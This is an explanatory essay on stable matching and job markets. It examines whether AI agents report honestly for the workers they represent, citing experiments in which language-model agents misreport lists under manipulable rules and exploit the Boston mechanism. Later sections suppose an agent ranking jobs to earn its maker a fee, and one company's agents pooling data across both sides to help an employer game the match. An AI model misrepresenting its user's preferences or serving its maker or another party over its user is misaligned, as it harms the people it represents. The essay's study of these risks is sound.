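### Why the gain shrinks in large markets

All of these examples are tiny. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, studied the lists that doctors and hospitals had actually submitted and called the opportunities for manipulation "surprisingly small". Of the 3,000 to 4,000 residency programmes taking part, fewer than 1% could have gained by cutting their lists short or understating their number of posts. The calculation treats the submitted lists as honest, so it could have missed gains by any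 programmes that were already shortening theirs.

This is probably because rejection chains seldom return to the employer that started them. In the market with Dev and Eva, a rejected worker has only one other place to go. In a market with thousands of employers, some will have empty posts, and a rejected worker will probably reach one of those before the chain returns to the first employer, leaving that employer with one fewer worker and no gain.

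In *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, Immorlica and Mahdian (2003) proved this for employers with one post each. If the people on one side list only a fixed number of partners, drawn at random, then as the market grows hardly anyone has different partners in different stable matches. Kojima and Pathak extended the result to employers with several posts, and to lies about the number of posts. In their model, the share of employers that could gain by lying when everyone else is honest falls towards zero as the market grows.

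Even if only a small share of employers can gain by misreporting, that share can include the employers that matter most. Kojima and Pathak describe a market in which two employers stay extremely popular however many others join, each with a one-in-three chance of being any given worker's first choice. However large the market grows, there is at least a 1 in 36 chance that two particular workers rank these employers in the same pattern as Dev and Eva, and then one of the employers can gain by shortening its list. To show that honesty by all employers is close to an equilibrium, Kojima and Pathak had to add a condition that rules out such employers, which corrected a claim by Immorlica and Mahdian. The theorem is therefore less reassuring about the two or three employers that every graduate wants to join.

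The result also depends heavily on short lists. Doctors in the data that Kojima and Pathak cite ranked about 15 programmes out of thousands. The proof allows lists to lengthen as the market grows, but only more slowly than the logarithm of the number of employers, which doubles between a thousand employers and a million. If every worker ranks every employer, the result can fail, because rejected workers keep applying and the chain of rejections has many more chances to return to the employer that started it. If an AI agent ranked two thousand vacancies for each user, the market would be far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

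That would not necessarily make lying profitable. Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno showed in 2017 that in random markets with unequal numbers on the two sides, few people have more than one stable partner, even when everyone submits a full list. Most job markets are unequal in this way. But the terms of a job can widen the range of stable matches again. *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2017) describes a central match for graduate students in which a programme could offer the same place with or without funding. It found that regular patterns in people's preferences over such terms left a large set of stable matches, and so more to gain by lying. Ordinary jobs also vary in pay and hours, so the doctors' figure of under 1% may be a poor guide to them.

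### When honesty is a gamble: the Boston mechanism

Some rules instead give applicants a reason to rank strategically. The immediate-acceptance rule that left Ana at the depot is called the Boston mechanism because Boston's public schools used it until the mid-2000s. As under the American doctors' trial rule, a pupil who missed a popular first choice could find her second choice already full.

Employers have no reason to lie under this rule, because they see who has applied and keep the best. But applicants can still have a reason to lie, even in large markets. Kojima and Pathak give a college admissions example in which applicants' incentive to lie stays large however many colleges there are.

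The Boston mechanism can also look better than it is. Davis and colleagues point out that it placed many pupils at the school they listed first, partly because families had learned to put a less popular school first. A job platform could report an equally high share of first choices by making people afraid to ask for what they want. Even a strategy-proof match can produce a misleadingly high share. In 2020, 46% of doctors in the American match got their stated first choice, although surveys suggest that doctors want similar programmes. One explanation is that they ranked only the programmes that had interviewed them.

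### What people do when honesty is safe

In most studies of honesty, researchers can't see what people really want. The Israeli psychology match offered a way round this because applicants could rank a programme's funded and unfunded places separately, and the funding had no conditions attached. Yet Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures*, found that applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one out. The match used deferred acceptance with the applicants proposing, so ranking the funded place first could not have lost them the unfunded one. Weaker applicants were more likely to make this mistake, perhaps because they thought that asking for less would improve their chances, as it often does elsewhere. A post on a market-design blog, *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), more cautiously suggests that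 applicants may have been confused.

American medical students make similar mistakes. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 of them a matching exercise, with money at stake, just after they had been through the real match, which worked in the same way. Ranking honestly was the best strategy in both, but 23% misreported the preferences they had been given in the exercise, even though they were well educated and had spent months preparing for the real match.

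In the Army trial, Davis and colleagues asked officers about their lists while they could still change them. Where career managers did the matching by hand, 24% of officers said that their lists always reflected their true preferences. Deferred acceptance raised this by 2.4 percentage points, to about 26%. Many more officers said that their first choice was genuine: 84% in the hand-matched markets, and 1.2 points more under deferred acceptance. When officers learned their results a few months later, just 69% said that they had put their true favourite first, with no detectable difference between the two matching methods.

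People may rank jobs dishonestly because they fail to see that honesty is best, distrust the organisers or find the rule too complicated. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino mention all three reasons in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), and found that AI agents reported honestly more often than people did in comparable experiments.

One response is to choose a rule whose safety is easier to see. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter test. At any point where a person could stop being honest, the worst outcome she could get by staying honest must be at least as good as the best she could get otherwise. She can then see that honesty is safe without working out what everyone else might do.

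Taking turns in person passes the test. A worker who picks her favourite from the jobs that remain gets it for certain, and any other choice gets her something worse. If the organisers instead collect written lists and a computer takes the turns, the outcome is the same but the method fails the test, because an honest list might leave her with her last choice while a false one might get her second choice. She has to reason through the rule to see that lying would never get her a better job than honesty would. Li found in laboratory experiments that people made far fewer mistakes when they chose in turn than when they submitted lists.

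Deferred acceptance fails for the same reason, and presenting it differently can't fully fix the problem. Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no stable rule can pass Li's test in general, even for one side of the market. One exception is when all employers rank the workers in the same order. The workers can then choose jobs in that order, and the result is both stable and obviously safe. But in most labour markets employers disagree about who is best.

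Designers can also build the rule around menus. In *MenuNet*, Sun and Yokoo (2026) trained a neural network to produce a menu for each student in a simulated school-choice system, giving the probability that each school would be available. The network receives everybody's preferences except those of the student whose menu it is producing, so she can't improve her menu by lying, however well or badly the network performs. The method doesn't guarantee stability, but no method could in this setting, because the limits on places were flexible. In simulations, students had fewer legitimate grievances about losing a place to someone with lower priority than when they took turns in random order, and fewer usable places went to waste than under deferred acceptance.

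### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem assumes that a worker can list every job she would accept. New York's school match allows pupils to list only 12 programmes out of about 500. Roughly three-quarters list fewer than 12, but the rest may have to leave out schools they like. A worker who can list only three jobs must decide whether to include a long shot, and if all three are long shots she may end up with nothing. Choosing which jobs to list is therefore a gamble, but it is still safe to rank those jobs in her true order, because the menu of jobs she could get doesn't depend on her list.

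Interviews have the same effect even without a formal cap. *Stable Matching with Predictions* (2026) notes that full preference lists are infeasible in the American doctors' match, which had over 50,000 applicants in 2024, because hospitals can interview only so many people. *Short Lists in Centralized Clearinghouses* (Arnosti, 2015) points out more generally that such frictions keep lists short even when people would accept many other partners. So applicants still have to guess their chances, but earlier, when they decide where to apply and interview. AI agents might spare workers some of this guesswork by making longer lists practical, but short lists also stop most employers from gaining by lying.

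The simple theorem about honesty also doesn't apply when couples can rank pairs of posts. About 4% of applicants in the doctors' match in the 1990s took part as couples. When a hospital releases one partner, the other may have to give up a post at a second hospital, which may already have turned away somebody it now wants. Roth and Peranson explain that a stable match may not exist in such a market.

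Contact before the match is a more serious threat to honest ranking, because the theorem assumes that everyone else's lists stay fixed. Suppose an officer likes three posts in the order A, B, C and doubts that A will take her. The commander at B offers to rank her first if she does the same for him. If she agrees, she is sure of B, but if she refuses and he moves her down his list, she could end up at C. Lying may be sensible for her, since the commander's list now depends on hers.

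The Army's website made this easier by showing a unit when an officer had ranked one of its jobs in the top 10% of her choices. After the trial, the Army told both sides not to ask for each other's rankings, and at least one career manager emailed officers urging them to list their "TRUE preferences". Even so, the share of officers who admitted to a false first choice rose from 30% in the trial's deferred acceptance markets to 46% in the corresponding markets a year later, and was 38% the year after that. Most officers in those later markets said they had altered their lists to secure a mutual first choice. Better explanations might have helped the Israeli applicants who turned down free money, but they were unlikely to stop officers who were misreporting on purpose. A job platform that showed employers how keen each applicant was, whether based on a ranking or guessed from clicks, would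 encourage the same bargaining.

The guarantee also covers only one run of the match. Officers change posts every few years and may meet the same commanders again, so breaking a promise can hurt them later. Davis and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse in smaller organisations, where a person is more likely to be caught. An AI platform might also reuse a worker's list after the match. If she truthfully lists a badly paid job as acceptable, a system that learns from her list could show her more badly paid jobs in her next search, or tell employers that she will accept less. Her honesty, though safe in the first search, could then cost her money in the second unless the platform used her list only for the first match.

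## Do AI agents report honestly for the people they represent?

Suppose Ana lets an AI agent rank the three jobs for her. Economists call Ana the agent's principal. The agent has to learn what she wants and then report it unaltered to the clearinghouse, and it can fail at either step.

The theorem that makes honest ranking safe covers only the reporting of preferences. If Ana's agent wrongly believes that she prefers the depot to the library, it can faithfully report that belief to a strategy-proof match and still lose her the library job. Her menu, meaning the jobs she could get by submitting some list, contained only those two. If the agent had wrongly put the clinic last instead, she would have lost nothing, because no list would have got her the clinic job. She couldn't tell from the result of the match whether her agent had understood her.

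Ana can rely on her agent to report her preferences honestly only if it pursues her interest. A false list can't get her a job she likes better, but it might benefit somebody else. If the agent's maker earned a fee for every worker it sent to the depot, the agent could rank the depot first on her list, and the algorithm would send her there.

People can also have reasons to mislead their own agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) modelled users with software that learns while repeatedly playing a game for them, and showed that users can generally gain by giving the software false information about themselves. A worker who would accept £30,000 might tell her negotiating agent that her minimum is £35,000, so that it holds out for more. Under deferred acceptance, a worker whose agent passes on her list unchanged has no such reason to lie, because lying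 to the agent has the same effect as lying to the clearinghouse, and that can't get her a better job.

### Five workers, five employers

Hoshino and colleagues gave each agent its preferences, so that they could test the reporting step on its own. Their markets had five workers and five employers, played by either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt told each agent to get a partner as high as possible on its true list. It also showed the agent everybody else's rankings, because complete information makes manipulation easiest. The researchers used five sets of rankings, described each market as a job market, high-school admissions or the allocation of nursery places, and compared seven ways of matching. They ran 100 trials of each combination of model, rankings, description and matching method, for a total of 21,000 matches.

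In two of the seven, the agents negotiated in writing for up to 30 rounds. One paired them at random in each round, and the other let the workers choose whom to approach. In the other five, the workers' agents submitted lists to a fixed rule. Three of these rules were deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism and taking turns in random order. The fourth, top trading cycles, lets workers swap their claims on the employers that rank them highest.

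The fifth, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, corrects a kind of waste seen in the opening example. The clinic held Ben and rejected Ana because of him, then dropped him for Cleo. Holding Ben did him no good and kept Ana and Cleo from their first choices. The adjusted rule finds such cases, removes the clinic from Ben's list and reruns the match. Ana then gets the clinic and Cleo gets the library, while Ben still goes to the depot. But Ben and the clinic are now a blocking pair, and workers can sometimes gain by misreporting under this rule.

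Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every condition. Negotiation between randomly paired agents did so in no more than 60% of trials in any condition. When workers chose whom to approach, the rate was below 70% in most conditions, though it reached 99% or 100% in three.

However, the negotiating agents were at a disadvantage because an employer and worker both left the market once they matched, so no employer could hold one applicant while waiting for a better one. Other forms of negotiation might do better. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) cites a 2008 simulation by Robert Axtell and Steven Kimbrough in which people searched for partners themselves and could change them later. Average welfare was higher than under deferred acceptance, although the matches were not guaranteed to be stable.

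### Honest when honesty pays

Hoshino and colleagues took three of their five sets of rankings, along with the instructions, from an experiment with people by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten. For two of those three sets, they compared how many participants submitted their true list.

| | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 55% | about 70% |
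| AI agents | 95% | 87% |

The agents were more honest than people under both rules. Their behaviour was also closer to the theory, because they were more honest under the rule where lying can't help than under the adjusted rule, where it sometimes can, while people were more honest under the adjusted rule.

Under the Boston mechanism, where lying often helps, the agents misreported far more often, and those that did generally fared at least as well as they would have with an honest list. They were less skilful at exploiting the adjusted rule, where many of their false lists left them worse off. The agents had instructions to get the best partner they could, and under deferred acceptance an honest list does that, so the high rate of honest reporting there doesn't mean that these models are honest by disposition. Anyone running a platform with something like the Boston mechanism should expect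 agents to exploit it, to the disadvantage of applicants who simply write down what they want.

The agents also had trouble with complicated rules, as people do. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but Gemini's agents were mostly honest under it only 70–90% of the time. They were mostly honest 99–100% of the time under a much simpler rule, in which workers took turns.

The effect of the market's description is more worrying for labour markets. Average honesty was about four percentage points lower when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rankings and rules were the same in all three versions. The drop appeared mainly in GPT-5.2, and the lowest stability figure for deferred acceptance, 86%, also came from a job market. Hoshino and colleagues don't establish the cause. The models may have learned from a lot of job-hunting advice, much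 of which recommends tactics that make sense in ordinary hiring but are useless in a central match.

### What the experiment leaves open

In a market of five workers and five employers, each worker can rank every employer, which nobody can do in a large labour market. The 100 trials in each condition also repeated the same market, so they measure how much a model's answers vary between attempts and give little evidence of how it would perform in different markets.

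Under the central rules, only the workers had agents that could misreport, while the employers' rankings were fixed. But when workers propose, only employers can gain by lying. Agents that exploited the Boston mechanism might also learn to lie for employers, and the experiment did not test whether they would.

If agents reported honestly 95% of the time, a match with 40,000 applicants would still contain about 2,000 false lists. Many of these might do no harm. If each of five workers' agents is honest 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 23% of markets will contain at least one false list, yet no condition had more than 14% unstable matches. An agent that could see everyone's rankings might have left out an employer that was certain to reject its worker, which would not change the match. In a real market, an agent would have to guess which employers those were, and a wrong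 guess could lose the worker a job.

The models may also have recognised the problem. The prompts didn't name the rules or say that honesty was the best strategy, but some agents mentioned both in their reasoning, presumably because the theory was in their training data. Hoshino and colleagues see this as useful, and suggest that organisers publish explanations of their rules for future models to learn from. That may work for a famous algorithm, but a platform's own variant could look like deferred acceptance without being strategy-proof. An agent that relied on what it had learned about deferred acceptance would then give its user bad advice.

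The paper's appendix prints the instructions for the efficiency-adjusted rule under the headings for both that rule and deferred acceptance. This is probably an error in the appendix, since the agents' honesty differed consistently between the two rules, which should not have happened if the instructions were identical. But the comparison between the rules depends on the agents having read different instructions.

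Newer models have replaced both models tested, and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning turned off. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes under deferred acceptance, but they might also be better at manipulating rules that aren't strategy-proof.

### A short explanation helps more than extra thought

Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, made more mistakes on a simpler task. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had them play students ranking four schools under deferred acceptance. The prompt included the student's true ranking and which schools most applicants favoured. The best answer was to copy the true ranking. On average, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, ranging from 1% to 8% by model.

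The 4.2% is the average share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order, and can't be compared directly with the 5% of false lists in the other experiment. Four schools make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours on a list gives an error of 17%. An average of 4.2% could therefore mean that as many as a quarter of the lists were wrong.

The average error fell to 0.2% when the models were given a short explanation that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and that a student's ranking affects only the order in which schools consider her. Prompting the models to plan through the rounds of the algorithm, or to think about what other students would do, made the rankings worse overall. Applicants don't need to reason this way under deferred acceptance, and doing so gives an agent more chances to abandon the right answer.

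Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that asks about one school at a time. They tested it in a market where the schools' priorities allow this version to meet Shengwu Li's stricter standard of obvious safety. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made no mistakes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 answers wrong. These errors are counted per question, so they can't be compared directly with the errors in complete rankings.

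Asking an agent to explain itself may not reveal whether it has understood. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the safest policy is to bid what the item is worth to you. The models often planned to bid a little less to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. Telling them that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Yet none of the 600 plans they wrote afterwards repeated the point. Another prompt raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43% but did not detectably improve the bids.

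More capable models were already close to reporting honestly, and they explained why much more often. Even so, a worker would do better to compare the submitted list with what she wants than to rely on her agent's explanation of its strategy.

### When agents answer offers or set their own price

Some agents may decide on each offer as it arrives instead of submitting a ranked list. In *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used speed-dating data to give five models scores for a current partner and a possible replacement, then asked whether they would switch. A higher score for the newcomer made switching more likely but not certain, and the models differed widely in how strongly they favoured the current partner. Deferred acceptance works only if an employer always replaces the applicant it is holding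 when one it ranks higher applies. An agent that sometimes fails to do this can leave a blocking pair, even without intending to misreport. The problem is avoided if the agent submits a complete list and ordinary software runs the rounds.

That division of labour also means that a language model does not need to run the match. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) examines whether models can find stable matches from ranked lists, but a few lines of conventional code can do this reliably.

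Even when a matching rule is strategy-proof for rankings, an agent still has to decide what pay to ask for. In the simulated gig market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026), eight language models ranked jobs and named a price for each. A version of job-proposing deferred acceptance then allocated the work. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, $727, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the advertised budget. GPT-5 earned $703 with winning bids at 74%. If their jobs had similar budgets, GPT-OSS-120B did about 40% more work for 3% more money.

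These agents worked for themselves, and the extra work didn't burden them as it would a person. An agent whose success was measured by total earnings or jobs won could follow the same strategy and leave its user overworked and badly paid. The platform's rules also affected the bidding. Chiu and colleagues report that when the platform published the previous round's winning prices, the agents undercut one another and spent less time improving their skills.

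### Personal agents and platform agents

Whether an agent serves its user depends partly on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues call personal agents "bring-your-own" agents, and platform agents "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. Their comparison, applied to job-hunting, looks like this:

| | Personal agent | Platform agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The user, advertisers, or a firm that bundles it with another product | The platform, which recovers the cost from employers, users or advertisers |
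| What data it has | The user's history across many sites, plus whatever each site lets it read | The platform's own detailed records, but often nothing about jobs elsewhere |
| Who can block it | Any platform it tries to use | Only the platform that runs it |
| Can the user take it elsewhere? | Yes | Usually not |

A platform has a reason to steer users towards matches that earn it money. A personal agent may not serve its user's interests either, depending on how its maker charges. A monthly subscription brings in more money the longer the user goes without a job. With a fee on hiring, the maker would usually prefer the user to take the first reasonable offer. If the fee is 10% of the first year's pay, holding out another month for a job that pays £2,000 more earns the maker only £200 extra, and the user might give up and leave in the meantime. Advertising could bring back the conflict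 of interest that users hoped to avoid by leaving the platform's agent.

The platform also controls access. Shahidi and colleagues (September 2025) describe platforms trying to keep outside agents away with lawsuits, terms of service and robots.txt files, which list what automated visitors may read. The internet company Cloudflare had begun letting websites charge software for each visit. Agents can respond by imitating a human visitor or running on the user's own computer. Platforms argue that outside agents use data the platforms paid to collect, while the agents' makers suspect the platforms of shutting out competition. The paper presents both positions, though one of its five authors worked for Amazon, which has a stake in the argument.

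Blocking an agent has the same effect on a worker as a recommender that hides vacancies. If the library advertises only on a site that bars Ana's agent, the library will be missing from her list even if the agent reports her preferences honestly. A platform agent on that site would find the library's vacancy but might miss the clinic's. A clearinghouse could avoid the problem by publishing every vacancy in a form that any agent can read and accepting lists from all agents.

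### One company on both sides

A single company could easily represent both workers and employers in the same market. People already use OpenAI's models to write job applications, Indeed uses them in some of its features, and OpenAI has announced its own jobs platform.

Two copies of a model don't share what they know about their users unless the company connects them. In the negotiations run by Hoshino and colleagues, the same model played both workers and employers, but everyone could see all the rankings, so the agents had no private rankings to share. The experiment also had no markets with a different model on each side, so it can't show whether agents built on the same model favour each other.

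Sharing data would be more dangerous, as the small market with Dev and Eva shows. The bakery could get Eva by striking Dev off its list, but both workers would then lose their first choices. Normally this is risky, because the bakery doesn't know whether the museum would drop Eva for Dev or whether she would then apply to the bakery. A company whose agents acted for all four participants would have their lists and could tell the bakery that the trick was certain to work.

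Dev and Eva would lose their first choices even if their agents reported honestly and nobody altered the algorithm. The result would also be stable for everyone's true preferences, so a search for blocking pairs would find none. In a large market with short lists, few employers could gain this way, but the company would be well placed to find those that could. It might also have a reason to help them, since an employer may hire every month while a worker looks for a job once every few years.

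A shared intermediary could also help both sides. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job-seeker who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will count against her. If both sides commit in advance to having their agents ask every permissible question, the question reveals nothing about her. When one company runs both agents, this protection depends on the company keeping what she tells her agent from the employer's agent.

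## Can AI learn preferences well enough to match people to ordinary jobs?

In the experiments on honesty, every agent began with a complete ranking. Someone looking for an ordinary job doesn't have one. Ranking 2,000 vacancies would take her more than 33 hours at one minute each, and every employer would have to rank its applicants too.

A better procedure can't always avoid this work. *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues, 2014) shows that the number of yes/no questions needed to find a stable match between n workers and n employers grows with n² in the worst case, or with n for each participant. People in a market a hundred times larger would then have to answer about a hundred times as many questions each. This holds for any kind of yes/no question, and even for procedures that only have to get most of the pairs right. It also holds if all the workers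 share their information freely with each other and all the employers do the same, so an AI system that knew every worker's preferences and another that knew every employer's would still have to exchange a lot of information.

Real preferences are rarely the worst case. When everyone ranks partners at random, deferred acceptance needs only about n log n applications in total. But a worker must know which of thousands of jobs she likes best before making her first application.

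The doctors' match keeps lists short by putting interviews first. *Clearing Matching Markets Efficiently* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) shows how a platform could reduce the work without hiding options. In their model, a worker and a firm both know how well her qualifications suit it, but the firm also has tastes that nobody can predict. Each firm sorts workers into bands with similar qualifications and tells its favourites in each band that it is interested. It also announces a minimum standard, which it raises as good applications come in. Workers apply only to firms whose standard they meet or that have contacted them. This nearly always produces a stable match, and the communication per person grows only with the square root of the market's size, so a market a hundred times larger needs roughly ten times as much from each person.

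Ashlagi and colleagues also cite a field experiment by John Horton on the freelance marketplace oDesk, now Upwork. Employers filled jobs at a 20% higher rate when they received recommendations that took account of workers' ability and availability.

### When should the platform choose?

*Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Shi, 2023) compares how platforms match customers with service providers. The best choice depends on whose preferences are "easy to describe", meaning a standard questionnaire can predict them accurately enough.

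| Whose preferences are easy to describe? | What suits the market | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the providers' | Customers search | Short-term rentals |
| Only the customers' | Providers search | Data entry |
| Neither side's | Both sides search | Childcare |
| Both sides' | The platform picks a few suitable partners | Furniture assembly |

The platform in the last row only recommends a few providers, so it does less than a clearinghouse. Shi's target is also easier to reach than Gale and Shapley's, because prices can adjust and people don't mind missing a slightly better partner. In suitable markets, the communication per person then grows only with the logarithm of the market's size, so it rises by about half when a market grows from 10,000 people a side to a million.

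Most permanent jobs look more like childcare than furniture assembly. A form can record the pay and hours someone wants, but it is bad at capturing what sort of manager she can stand. If AI could learn such preferences from a conversation, some markets would move towards the bottom row, and letting the platform choose would make more sense.

### From a paragraph to a ranking

In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) tested a version of this idea on 781 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. The participants described the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. One ruled out anything that needed a microphone or webcam, and another wanted no tasks about animals after seeing upsetting material in one. The participants then ranked 50 tasks, which varied in hourly pay,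 length and type of work.

A language model used each person's description to score every task against a gamble between her favourite and her least favourite. The score was the model's estimate of the chance of getting her favourite at which she would be equally happy with the gamble or with the task for certain. If she would accept the gamble only when it offered at least a 70% chance of her favourite, the task scored 0.7. The model chose her least favourite from the description, but her favourite came from her own ranking, so the experiment did not test whether the AI could find it.

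The rankings people made by hand were poor. Sorting a shuffled list of 50 tasks takes about 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the random order they started in. Most people had pulled their favourites to the top and left the rest roughly where they were. The model's rankings matched people's own far more closely than expected by chance, and the match was closest for people who had moved the most tasks, so some of the disagreement probably came from unfinished lists.

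With no reliable ranking to check against, Rusak and colleagues asked people to choose. They simulated markets of 50 people with either similar or very different tastes and assigned tasks in three ways:

- People took turns in random order, using their own rankings.
- Each person applied for a single task and got nothing if someone else won it.
- Each person received the same amount of artificial money to spend on chances of getting tasks, and the AI's scores determined how to spend it.

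Two days later, 704 participants came back and picked their favourite of the tasks these methods had given them, without knowing which task came from which method.

When tastes differed, about 45% of people chose the task from the single application, about 35% chose the task from taking turns, and the fewest chose the task from the AI-based method. When tastes were similar, the AI-based method's share rose considerably and the single application's fell to about 30%. Rusak and colleagues conclude that people prefer AI-generated matches to simpler alternatives when competition is heavy. But the most popular method in those markets was taking turns, which is simple and used people's own rankings.

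The design also uses one rule for the AI's scores and another for the human rankings, so it is unclear whether the preferences or the rule made the difference. Running the same rule on both sets of preferences would have been a cleaner test.

The experiment also did not vary the number of options. In a companion study, teams of MBA students ranked 31 company projects, one of which they would work on for a semester. They also left their lists partly unsorted, but less so than participants in the experiment. The list was shorter and the stakes were higher, and either could explain the improvement. The case for using AI on very long lists rests on saving time, since a paragraph takes no longer to write for 2,000 jobs than for 50.

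### Two meetings against infinitely many clones

Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, is much more pessimistic. Liang models each person as a point in a space with one dimension for every trait that matters, and assumes that people want a partner as close to themselves as possible. A searcher can meet a few people and pick the closest, or let a platform compare AI clones, which are copies of people with a random error added to every trait. The platform picks the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone.

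Suppose people differ in only one trait, with the searcher at zero and everyone else spread evenly between −1 and 1. The closest of m people she meets will be 1/(m+1) away on average. If the typical error in a clone is 0.05, even a person whose clone matches hers exactly will be about 0.056 away on average. Meeting 17 people brings the average distance to 1/18, or just under 0.056, which beats the platform no matter how many clones it compares. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings is always enough to beat the platform, and that with enough traits the number is two.

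In Liang's simulation, two meetings began to outperform a search of 10,000 clones when the number of traits reached about 150. Each extra trait is another thing a clone can get wrong. As traits are added, a resemblance between two clones is more often the result of errors that happen to line up, and the people they represent may have little in common.

Those two meetings achieve little, however. By Liang's formulas, with 150 traits a random stranger is 0.993 away from the searcher on average, and the better of two strangers is 0.990 away. By the same reasoning, even meeting 1,000 people would only reduce the distance to about 0.95. Almost everyone in the model is about equally unsuitable, so no kind of search helps much. The clones are also very inaccurate with this many traits. Each clone's typical error is about 0.22 per trait, while a random person typically differs from the searcher by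 only about 0.08. Liang also shows that, for any fixed number of traits, the platform's best match approaches a perfect one as the errors shrink. The theorem is a good reason to doubt a platform that advertises how many candidates it compares, but a weak argument for interviewing two people and choosing between them.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they assume such different things.

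| | Free-text experiment | Clone model |
|---|---|---|
| What people care about | Mainly pay, length and type of task | Any number of unrelated traits |
| What the AI can get wrong | The worker's tastes | Both people |
| What the AI competes with | A half-sorted ranking of 50 tasks | Perfect judgement of the few people met |
| Who identifies the favourite | The worker | The AI |

A warehouse shift is close to the first column, and a job that depends on getting on with a particular manager is closer to the second. Employers usually combine the two methods by using software to draw up a shortlist and then interviewing the people on it. Liang conjectures that combining them would hardly help when the number of traits is very large, because the shortlist would be almost random. It should help more when a few traits largely determine how well a person and a job match, or when some traits predict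 others.

Real interviewers' judgement is imperfect, and so are AI predictions of how much people will like each other. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI twins of 710 people, built from recordings of their video calls with strangers. It paired the twins in simulated conversations and compared the results with how much the real people had liked each other after a call that the twins had no data from. The correlation was 0.277, where 1 would be perfect. A model that read the real call and a simple statistical formula based on questionnaires and people's past ratings did only slightly better, at 0.321 and 0.330 respectively.

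The simulated conversations did contain some information that the formula lacked, but the twins' ratings were poor predictors of their owners' preferences. When Ye and colleagues used the ratings to predict which of two people had liked the other more, the predictions were right only 53–54% of the time. Making the twins sound more like their owners didn't help. Liking a stranger on a call also differs from wanting to work with them, so a hiring platform would need its own test.

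### What one wrong comparison can do

An AI that ranks thousands of jobs and applicants will get some comparisons wrong. Suppose the library in the opening example gives experience 60% of the weight and a test 40%. Ana scores 8 for experience and 5 on the test, Cleo scores 6 and 7.5, and Ben is well behind. Ana's total is 6.8 and Cleo's is 6.6, so Ana should rank first. But the library's software estimates the weights from past hires, and gives experience 55% and the test 45%. Ana's total is now 6.65 and Cleo's is 6.675, so the software ranks Cleo first in the library's list, while every other list is correct.

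Deferred acceptance then runs as follows:

1. Ana and Ben apply to the clinic, which holds Ben. Cleo applies to the library, which holds her.
2. Ana applies to the library. The software prefers Cleo, so the library turns Ana away.
3. Ana applies to the depot, which holds her, and the algorithm stops.

Ana prefers the library to the depot, and the library really prefers Ana to Cleo, so Ana and the library are a blocking pair, though checking the algorithm would reveal nothing wrong.

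Some ranking mistakes don't affect the match. In this example, there are twelve ways to swap two adjacent entries on one of the six lists. Six of these swaps leave the match unchanged, and the other six each create a blocking pair. If the software had swapped Cleo and Ben on the library's list, for instance, the match would have been the same.

Stable matches are fragile in large markets too. *Robustness of Stable Matchings When Attributes and Salience Determine Preferences* (Ronen, Ravi and Kraus, 2026) cites work on large random markets in which a stable match typically became unstable after a single swap in the preference lists. But one blocking pair makes a whole match unstable, even though most of its pairs may be fine. *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings* (2024) reports that it took an average of about 50 random swaps on every list before a given pair stopped belonging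 to any stable match.

Ronen and colleagues also give a practical method for calculating how far an employer's weights can shift before a match breaks. In the example, the library's weights can shift by a little over four percentage points. A platform could use this method to find the close calls and ask the employer only about those. "Do you prefer Ana or Cleo?" is much easier to answer than "What exactly is experience worth to you?" Shahidi and colleagues count knowing when to consult the user among the main problems in designing agents.

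### When clicks count as the report

A job site could infer someone's ranking of jobs from the vacancies she opens, how long she reads them and what she says in chat, instead of using a written description. She would then have a reason to change her behaviour, because the site would treat it as a report of her preferences.

People already change their behaviour to influence what recommenders show them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had 657 people listen to random songs on it, varying only the instructions. People who were told that the system mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who were told that it tracked listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they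 did such things in daily life, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. A job-seeker who would accept night work might likewise avoid opening an advertisement for it, for fear of seeing little else.

Deferred acceptance still gives Ana no reason to want a false list, but the system may infer one from her ordinary clicks. If she keeps reopening the depot's advertisement because the hours are confusing, the system may rank the depot first. To get her true list submitted, she has to guess how the system interprets her behaviour and act accordingly, which is the kind of guesswork a strategy-proof rule is meant to remove.

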